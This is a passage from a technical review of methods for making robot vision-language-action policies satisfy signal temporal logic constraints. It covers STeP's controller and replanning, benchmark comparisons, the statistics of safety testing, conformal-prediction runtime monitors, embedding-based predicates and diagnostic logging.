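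A program then splits the formula into one subtask per goal and attaches every standing rule to each subtask. In Torshizi and colleagues' example, a robot opens a drawer, picks something up and places it. The table adds invented details: the object is a bowl, the task may take up to 60 seconds, and *Clear* means that the gripper and anything it holds are more than 5 cm from a glass on the table.

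| Subtask | Formula | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | $F_{[0,20]}(\text{Open}) \wedge G_{[0,60]}(\text{Clear})$ | Open |
| Grasp the bowl | $F_{[20,40]}(\text{Grasped}) \wedge G_{[0,60]}(\text{Clear})$ | Pick |
| Put it in the drawer | $F_{[40,60]}(\text{Placed}) \wedge G_{[0,60]}(\text{Clear})$ | Place |

A fixed list links each goal predicate to a skill, so *Grasped* always calls the picking software. When the robot achieves a goal, it moves on to the next row and the old goal no longer applies. The rule about the glass applies throughout, but the second subtask doesn't mention the drawer. If the drawer slid shut while the robot was reaching for the bowl, no requirement would be violated until the placing failed. An author could add a standing rule that the drawer must be open whenever the robot is holding the bowl.

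### Control that rewards robustness

For each subtask, a planner first computes a collision-free path for the arm. To pick up an object, the arm moves to a grasp position generated by Contact-GraspNet, a separate neural network. Once the gripper holds the object, the software treats the object as part of the arm when checking for collisions.

A predictive controller then follows the path. Ten times per second, it considers the next 16 actions, chooses the best sequence, executes only the first action and starts again. The best sequence minimises

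$$\sum_{k} \Big( w_k\,\|q_k - q_k^{\text{ref}}\|^2 + c(a_k) - \lambda\,\rho \Big).$$

The first term penalises the distance between the predicted joint angles $q_k$ and the planned path. The second penalises large or jerky actions, and the third rewards the smoothed robustness $\rho$ of the subtask's formula. If the planned path brings the bowl within 4 cm of the glass, the controller can swing the arm wider, which increases the first penalty but also raises the robustness.

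Robustness is a reward here, not a constraint, so the controller may allow a small violation when avoiding it would take the arm far from its path. The prediction covers only the arm and assumes that everything else stays where the robot last observed it, so it treats a person's moving hand as stationary for the next 1.6 seconds.

### Reporting what failed and planning again

While the arm moves, a monitor computes the robustness of the current formula. It calls the vision-language model again if the robustness of a safety condition falls below a threshold, or if a goal's time window ends before the robot has achieved the goal. The threshold isn't used for goals because a goal's robustness is normally negative while the robot is still on its way, for example when the arm hasn't yet reached the bowl it has to grasp.

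The report gives the requirement, the time and the margin. If the bowl came within 4 cm of the glass at second 45, the report would list *Clear*, 45 seconds and −0.01 m. The model also receives the original formula, the previous plan and a log. The log has one entry per second, each with a camera image, the robot's joint positions, the current subtask and the robustness values.

Torshizi and colleagues tested this with a second drawer task. The instruction was "close the drawer", but a ketchup bottle inside blocked it. The first attempt ran out of time, and in the log the drawer's score improved and then levelled off. The score would have kept improving if the drawer had only been closing slowly. From the log and a new image, the model could infer that the robot had to remove the bottle first. Given up to three chances to replan, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of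 20 without the log.

If the log made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 5% of the time. The comparison also removed the whole log, including the images and joint positions, so it does not show how much the robustness values contributed.

### Results, and how much of them STL explains

LIBERO-Constrained adds constraints to the LIBERO manipulation tasks. It has 49 task-constraint pairs: 23 spatial (such as keeping out of a region), 8 logical (such as following a required order), 11 temporal (such as waiting or meeting a deadline) and 7 that mix these types. Torshizi and colleagues compared STeP with SmolVLA and with a version of STeP without STL, in which the vision-language model directly writes a cost function for the controller.

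| Measure | SmolVLA | Without STL | STeP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 35% | 27% | 88% |
| Runs with a violation | 53% | 55% | 20% |
| Safe success, all | 14% | 20% | 80% |
| Safe success, spatial | 22% | 17% | 74% |
| Safe success, logical | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Safe success, temporal | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Safe success, mixed | 0% | 0% | 86% |

STeP's percentages are consistent with one run per combination and 39 safe successes in 49 runs. With a sample that small, the true rate could be between about 66% and 89%. The percentages for the version without STL are consistent with 51 combinations, so the two test sets may have differed slightly. Neither the small sample nor this possible difference could explain a 60-point gap between the two versions.

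The comparison with SmolVLA is weak evidence about STL on its own. STeP had a motion planner, a specialised grasping network and the exact position of every object from the simulator, whereas SmolVLA worked from camera images. Even with these advantages, STeP completed only 82% of the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 87% for SmolVLA and the 97% that π0.5's developers report.

The order reversed when the objects started in unfamiliar positions. STeP succeeded in 54% to 85% of runs, depending on the task group, and π0.5 in 17% to 38%. Torshizi and colleagues attribute this to STeP computing a new grasp and path for each object's actual position, which a system without STL could do just as well.

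The version without STL is a fairer comparison because it has the same vision-language model, predicates and type of controller. But its task success was also far lower, at 27% against 88%, so it often failed at the manipulation itself. STL therefore seems to do more than enforce the constraints. The fixed pattern divides the task into stages, assigns a skill to each and defines when each is finished. A language model that writes a cost function freely may get any of these wrong. Torshizi and colleagues do not report a test that keeps the subtasks and removes only the robustness reward from the controller, which would show how much that reward contributes.

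In experiments on a physical arm, both versions located objects with a camera, and STeP still had the higher safe success rate in all four types of task (avoiding regions, sorting, sharing a workspace and handling fragile objects), by up to 45 percentage points. Exact object positions from the simulator therefore can't explain its advantage.

### Deadlines beyond 1.6 seconds

The controller looks ahead sixteen actions, which is 1.6 seconds at ten actions per second. That is enough to steer around a glass, but most deadlines are further away. The vision-language model handles those deadlines by scheduling the time windows, and the controller mainly follows the planned path at its usual pace. According to Torshizi and colleagues, the controller can wait when it is ahead of schedule but is less able to catch up when it is behind.

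Suppose the robot must open the drawer by second 20. At second 17, after a delay, it still needs 4 seconds at its usual pace or 3 seconds at full speed, so it could just meet the deadline at full speed. But the controller's prediction ends at second 18.6, so the deadline hardly affects its choice. The prediction first reaches the deadline at second 18.4, when only 1.6 seconds are left and the remaining movement takes 1.95 seconds at full speed.

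The monitor reports a missed goal only after the window has closed. Replanning may still get the drawer open, but it can't make the original formula true. An earlier warning would require an estimate of how long the rest of the subtask will take. The lookahead test of Yüksel and Aksaray gets this estimate by simulating a backup policy. STeP already has a planned path to the target, so its software could compare the path's expected duration with the time left. At second 17, this comparison would reveal the one-second shortfall while the arm could still make up the time.

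## Testing the result and reading the guarantee

Most papers on constrained policies publish the STL satisfaction rate and the task success rate separately, which leaves open how many runs were safe successes, with the formula satisfied and the task completed. With soft decoding under the avoidance rule, for example, SPOC satisfied the formula in 93% of 200 episodes and completed the task in 76%, as Kapoor and colleagues report. That makes 186 compliant runs, 14 violations and 152 completed tasks. If the robot completed its task in all 14 violating runs, perhaps by cutting through a forbidden region, only 138 runs did both, or 69%. If it failed in all 14, the joint rate is 76%. For a satisfaction rate $A$ and a success rate $B$, the joint rate $J$ obeys

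$$\max(0,\ A + B - 1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(A, B).$$

Hard decoding both complied with the same rule and succeeded at the task in 72.5% of runs, near the middle of that range. Authors could settle such comparisons by publishing four counts: runs that did both, runs that only complied, runs that only succeeded, and runs that did neither.

### Numbers that need a companion

A satisfaction rate means little without the base policy's rate. Without constraints, PoliFormer satisfied the ordering rule in 71% of runs and the no-return rule in 82%. Soft decoding raised these rates to similar levels, 95% and 94%, but it removed 83% of the ordering violations and only 67% of the no-return violations.

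Some rules make some tasks impossible, so a policy's task success should be compared with the maximum possible under the rules. A planner given the whole map, including the target's position, can find that maximum by counting the episodes in which a compliant route to the target exists. If 160 of 200 episodes have such a route, a policy that complies and succeeds in 150 is close to the maximum.

A policy can have positive average robustness and still break its rule often. In the drone tests by Wang and colleagues, the base policy, which never received a formula, averaged 0.07 on formulas with new structures but violated them in 43% of its flights. The policy trained with double weight on robustness averaged 1.81 on formulas with new parameters, but its worst flight scored −7.31. The worst score shows how serious a violation can get, but it tends to fall with more flights. The 5th-percentile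 score is a steadier measure of bad outcomes.

### How much a test can show

Yüksel and Aksaray ran each configuration 200 times with the lookahead test and recorded no violations. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of 200 clean runs is $(1-p)^{200}$. This chance drops to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

The test alone therefore rules out rates above 1.5% with 95% confidence. A robot that carries out 100 missions a day at that rate would break the rule once or twice a day. As a rule of thumb, $n$ clean runs rule out rates above about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and showing it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

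When violations do occur, the confidence interval for the violation rate has a lower bound above zero as well as an upper bound. Zoellner and colleagues' guided arm had 2 violations in 50 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%.

These calculations assume independent runs. Wang and colleagues' 600 flights on seen formulas cover only 60 combinations of formula, instruction and warehouse, with ten flights each. If flights in the same combination tend to have the same outcome, with a correlation of $r$, the number of independent flights that would be equally informative is

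$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{600}{1 + 9r}.$$

At $r = 0.5$, that is only 109 flights.

Comparing two methods takes fewer runs if both face the same episodes. Suppose methods A and B run on the same 200 episodes and their outcomes differ in 12, with A alone succeeding in 10 and B alone in 2. That gap of 4 percentage points could easily be chance if the methods had run on different episodes. In a matched comparison, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the methods were equally good.

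More runs cannot correct for a test that differs from deployment. Suppose a policy breaks its rule in 1% of runs in ordinary houses and 20% of runs in houses with narrow corridors. If 5% of the test houses have narrow corridors, the measured rate is about 2%. In a neighbourhood where half the houses do, the rate would be 10.5%. In their three-region experiment, Yüksel and Aksaray ran every configuration 200 times in the same house, so the task success rates describe that house. Kapoor and colleagues used many generated houses but placed the forbidden regions at random, whereas a real user is more likely to forbid a room the robot would otherwise enter.

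### What a proof covers

Kapoor and colleagues write that SafeDec's actions "provably satisfy" the formula "under assumed dynamics". The proof of the lookahead test has a similar condition, and the November revision adds the requirement that the backup policy satisfy the formula from the starting state. Each proof is about a model, so it applies to a physical robot only if the robot moves as the model predicts, the map and the robot's estimate of its position are correct, and the predicates describe what the user cares about.

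Predicates are the easiest of these to neglect, because simulating the formula does not reveal a badly defined one. If *Bedroom* refers only to the robot's centre, a robot 40 cm wide can satisfy a rule to stay out of the bedroom while its centre is 10 cm outside the room and 10 cm of its base is inside.

An experiment with hard decoding suggests how large such gaps can be. Kapoor and colleagues wrote formulas for fragile and dangerous objects, then measured the safety cost that SafeVLA's developers had defined for those objects. Adding hard decoding to FLaRe lowered the cost only from 0.192 to 0.115, although hard decoding blocks every action that it predicts will violate the formula. The published results do not show whether the formulas missed some of the events included in the cost or the motion model failed to predict them.

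### How prediction errors grow

To test the motion model, Kapoor and colleagues added random noise to every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m in position and 1° in heading. These are 5% of a forward move and 3.3% of a large turn. They describe the resulting drop in STL satisfaction as "relatively small" for all three policies, under both hard and soft decoding.

SafeDec has a good chance of passing this test because it predicts only one step from the robot's known position. A heading error of 1° shifts a 0.2 m move sideways by 3.5 mm, so the total error is usually around a centimetre. This matters only when the robot is within about a centimetre of a boundary. The noise also averages out over time, unlike the error from a worn wheel that always pulls the robot to the left.

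Predictions over many steps are much more fragile. If an existing error grows by a factor of $K$ at each step and each step adds at most $w$, the error after $k$ steps is at most

$$e_k = w\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{k-1}).$$

For $K = 1$, this is $kw$. The table shows the bound for $w = 1$ cm, along with the typical sideways drift from SafeDec's heading noise if a robot drives forward 0.2 m per step without correcting its course.

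| Steps ahead | Bound, $K = 1$ | Bound, $K = 1.05$ | Typical drift from heading noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 0.06 m |
| 50 | 0.50 m | 2.1 m | 0.7 m |
| 150 | 1.5 m | 301 m | 3.7 m |

The drift grows with $k^{1.5}$ because each heading error affects every later move. A robot that measures its position and steers back will stay much closer to its route. For such a robot, noise mainly causes delay, so any deadline should include spare steps. If each 0.2 m move may fall 5% short, a 6 m drive can take 32 moves instead of 30, and the lookahead test should use 32.

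### Buying tolerance with a margin

Tightening means requiring a robustness above some positive number instead of above zero. By the theorem of Das and colleagues, a trajectory with robustness $\rho$ can absorb any displacement smaller than $\rho/L$, where $L$ is the largest Lipschitz constant among the predicates. Since the position error after $k$ steps is at most $e_k$, a predicted trajectory $\hat x$ guarantees compliance if

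$$\rho(\hat x) > L \max_k e_k.$$

Suppose a robot must reach the charger within 40 steps and avoid the bedroom, and its position error grows by at most 1 cm per step. Distance has Lipschitz constant $L = 1$, so the required robustness is 0.40 m. A simulated run that stops 0.05 m from the centre of the charger has a docking margin of 0.45 m. If it also stays at least 0.45 m from the bedroom, it passes. With a 50-step limit, no run can pass, because the docking margin never exceeds 0.5 m.

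Tightening each predicate separately wastes less margin. The software subtracts $Le_k$ from the margin of a predicate $k$ steps ahead, then computes the score as usual. A run that docks at step 12 loses only 0.12 m of its docking margin, even if the formula covers 150 steps. For steps the robot has already completed, the software subtracts only the error in measuring the robot's position.

The lookahead proof needs one more change to handle disturbances, because after a slip the backup policy may choose a different route that fails the test. The software can avoid this by storing the action sequence that passed. If the slip moves the robot by at most 1 cm and leaves its heading unchanged, every remaining position in the stored sequence also shifts by at most 1 cm. Each of these positions is now one step closer, so its tightening shrinks by 1 cm. The tightened score therefore cannot fall,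 and the stored sequence still passes. Heading errors need a larger allowance because their effect grows with the distance still to travel.

### A lower bound from recorded runs

Worst-case bounds become large because they allow every step to go wrong in the same direction. Conformal prediction uses measured errors instead. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to a system that is partway through a run:

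1. A trained predictor extends the recorded part of the run to the formula horizon, and a program computes the robustness $\rho(\hat x)$ of the result.
2. The developer does the same for $n$ earlier runs, called calibration runs, at the same point in time. Their true robustness $\rho(x)$ is known, so each has a prediction error $R = \rho(\hat x) - \rho(x)$.
3. The program sorts these errors and takes $C$, the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ from the bottom, where $\delta$ is the accepted failure probability.
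4. The new run's robustness is at least $\rho(\hat x) - C$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The method works because the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of errors. With 199 calibration runs and $\delta$ = 5%, $C$ is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 0.30 m, a run with a predicted robustness of 0.45 m has a lower bound of 0.15 m, and the monitor reports that the run will comply. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the method gives no bound.

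The predictor may be a neural network of any quality, since a poor one only makes $C$ larger. For a simulated F-16 aircraft, Lindemann and colleagues used 5,680 calibration flights to predict whether the altitude would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. The bound held in 96 of 100 test flights. For a simulated car required to stay in its lane through a long turn, they used 200 calibration drives, and the bound held in 95 of 100 test drives for each of two controllers. In one drive with the controller trained by imitation, the monitor predicted compliance but the car broke the rule.

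Like the limit on wrong translations, the 5% is a share of all runs, not just those the monitor clears. The probability is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the rate can exceed 5% with an unlucky set.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect version, which bounds the error in each predicted state and then computes the worst score within those bounds. This version shows which predicate is at risk and when, so it helps a planner repair the route. But it divides the failure probability among the predicted steps. With 200 steps and $\delta$ = 5%, each step gets 0.025%, and a finite bound requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The 200 drives were far too few, so they used only the direct version for the car.

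### Monitoring from images

No one appears to have published a version of this method for a full VLA. The closest work is *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor that estimates predicates from images and can switch between formulas without retraining. The formulas describe the recent past, for example "the way ahead has been clear for the last 16 steps", so the monitor can confirm that a robot has kept a rule but does not predict whether it will meet a deadline.

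Hoxha and colleagues compared two designs at 90% confidence on a simulated robot crossing a path with pedestrians. In the first, a network estimates and stores the current values of seven predicates, and a program combines them over time. In the second, a network directly estimates the scores of 70 short temporal formulas. For "always clear ahead", the first design's allowance for error grew from 0.21 over a one-step window to 2.25 over 16 steps, because it had to cover the worst of many separate estimates. The second design's allowance grew only from 0.33 to 0.56.

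Those allowances apply to one randomly chosen moment per run. A monitor that runs continuously needs a bound that holds at every moment, which requires a much larger allowance. For the second design and a four-step window, the allowance rose from 0.39 to 5.82, and the share of moments that the monitor could certify as safe fell from 97% to 50%.

Both designs achieved the promised 90% coverage on recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company. They could also be very conservative. One combination of three requirements held 34% of the time, but the better design certified it only 2.6% of the time. Hoxha and colleagues used simple overhead pictures drawn from the recorded data as inputs, so the test did not include the difficulties of real camera images.

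### Why a new policy needs a new calibration

The calibration runs and the new run must come from the same distribution. Lindemann and colleagues therefore trained and calibrated a separate predictor for each of the car's two controllers. A constraint method also changes the distribution, so runs of unmodified FLaRe cannot calibrate a monitor for FLaRe with hard decoding. A new formula can change the distribution even if the policy's weights stay the same, because the robot will take different routes.

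Selecting the action chunk with the highest predicted robustness is especially harmful because it favours chunks whose scores are too optimistic. If the bound fails for 5% of chunks and the software draws ten independently, there is a 40% chance that the bound fails for at least one of them. The developer should therefore record calibration runs with the complete system, including the selection step and any fallback. If the software uses $C$ to decide when to intervene, updating $C$ changes the system, and the developer needs fresh runs to check the new version.

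If the distribution changes between calibration and deployment but no event's probability changes by more than $\eta$, the bound still holds with probability at least $1 - \delta - \eta$. A change of 10 percentage points could thus reduce a 95% guarantee to 85%. Hoxha and colleagues suggest robust versions of conformal prediction for such shifts. These widen the bound in advance, but the developer has to estimate how large the shift could be.

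### When the robot has to see the predicate

Several of the strongest results come from robots that did not have to locate objects themselves. STeP in simulation and constrained flow matching both received exact object positions from the simulator. English and colleagues explain that this isolates the effect of their control method, but they acknowledge that it departs from a main reason for using VLAs, which is to act directly on camera images.

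A position error uses up the margin just as a prediction error does. English and colleagues keep the gripper 1 cm away from obstacles. If a camera system places a bottle 3 cm from its true position, the gripper can hit the bottle while the computed clearance is still positive. Raising the margin to 4 cm would cover this error, but it might keep the gripper out of the only gap on a crowded table, and no margin would protect against hitting a bottle that the cameras fail to detect.

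Some predicates have no obvious measurement at all. "The gripper is holding the cup" normally requires a separate detector, and every new concept requires another one. Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, propose to define such predicates with example images. A pretrained vision model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The predicate holds when the current image's embedding $z_t$ is close enough to that of at least one example:

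$$\min_{g} \|z_t - z_g\| \le \epsilon.$$

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents Embedding Temporal Logic, which combines predicates based on distances to example images with the operators "always", "eventually" and "until". One example is the rule that an object must always remain ungrasped. Over four frames, the distances to the example images were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold was 0.409. Only the last distance exceeds the threshold, and the gripper holds the object in that frame.

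The choice of threshold depends on whether a missed detection or a false one is worse. One option is to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real events detected). Another is to use conformal prediction to guarantee high recall. In a navigation test, the conformal threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. High recall is the safe choice for "never near the stove", where a missed detection hides a violation, but the wrong one for "eventually docked", where a false detection makes the monitor report that the robot has docked when it hasn't.

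| Test | Embedding monitor, F1 | Comparison, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated navigation | 0.80–0.85 | – |
| Simulated arm, average of three tasks | 0.817 | 0.790 (best other embedding method) |
| Simulated arm, sorting only | 0.593 | 0.585 (another embedding method) |
| Recordings of physical arms | 0.813 | 0.390 (Qwen2-VL-2B) |

In the navigation test, the monitor also agreed with the true state more than 96% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that never detects an event would still be right 90% of the time if the event occurred in 10% of frames. The test on physical arms had only five recordings. The monitor put the stages of the task in the right order in four of them, and in the fifth, different stages had overlapping embeddings. The test used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

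With this approach, a developer chooses examples and a threshold instead of building a detector. Unlike STL, the published logic has no time windows, so it cannot express "within 150 steps". A margin of 0.08 in embedding distance does not correspond to any number of centimetres, so a developer cannot compare it with a known position error. A method that blocks actions in advance would also need a world model to predict future embeddings.

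### Failures and their traces in the logs

To show why a run failed, or whether a successful run was close to failing, the software has to record more than a final satisfaction rate. At every step, it has to record the base policy's probabilities, the result of each check, the size of any correction, and the predicted and measured next state. It should also record the exact robustness, and the predicate and step that determined it.

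| Failure | Trace in the log |
|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics model | Measured positions keep differing from predictions in the same direction |
| Outdated map | The software commands forward moves, but the position stays the same |
| Localisation error | The position jumps further in one step than the robot can move |
| Missed object | Force sensors register contact while the computed clearance is positive |
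| Rule never triggered | The "if" condition is false throughout, and every run scores well |
| Deadline that keeps moving | The time left does not fall by one at each step |
| Smoothing error | The smoothed score is positive and the exact score is negative |
| Mismatched units | The same predicate determines the score in almost every run |
| Overcautious backup policy | The software blocks many actions early, and the robot meets its deadline with many steps to spare |
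| No permitted action | Every action fails its check, followed by undefined probabilities or a switch to the backup policy |
| Policy in unfamiliar states | After large corrections, the robot turns back and forth or hardly moves |
| Outdated calibration | More than 5% of runs end below a lower bound set for 5% |

Some traces have more than one possible cause. Runs with constrained flow matching took 300 steps on average, compared with 262 for AEGIS. English and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to the policy producing neutral actions when its camera images were uninformative, rather than to the corrections. The log can be used to test such an explanation. If the corrections are close to zero while the arm stands still, the constraint is not holding it back at that moment.

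Developers can cause a failure on purpose to check that the log would reveal it. If they move the charger 30 cm on the map but leave the real one where it is, the robot will stop in the wrong place and the software will still record a positive docking margin. Only a separate measurement, such as the charging current, will show that the robot has not docked.
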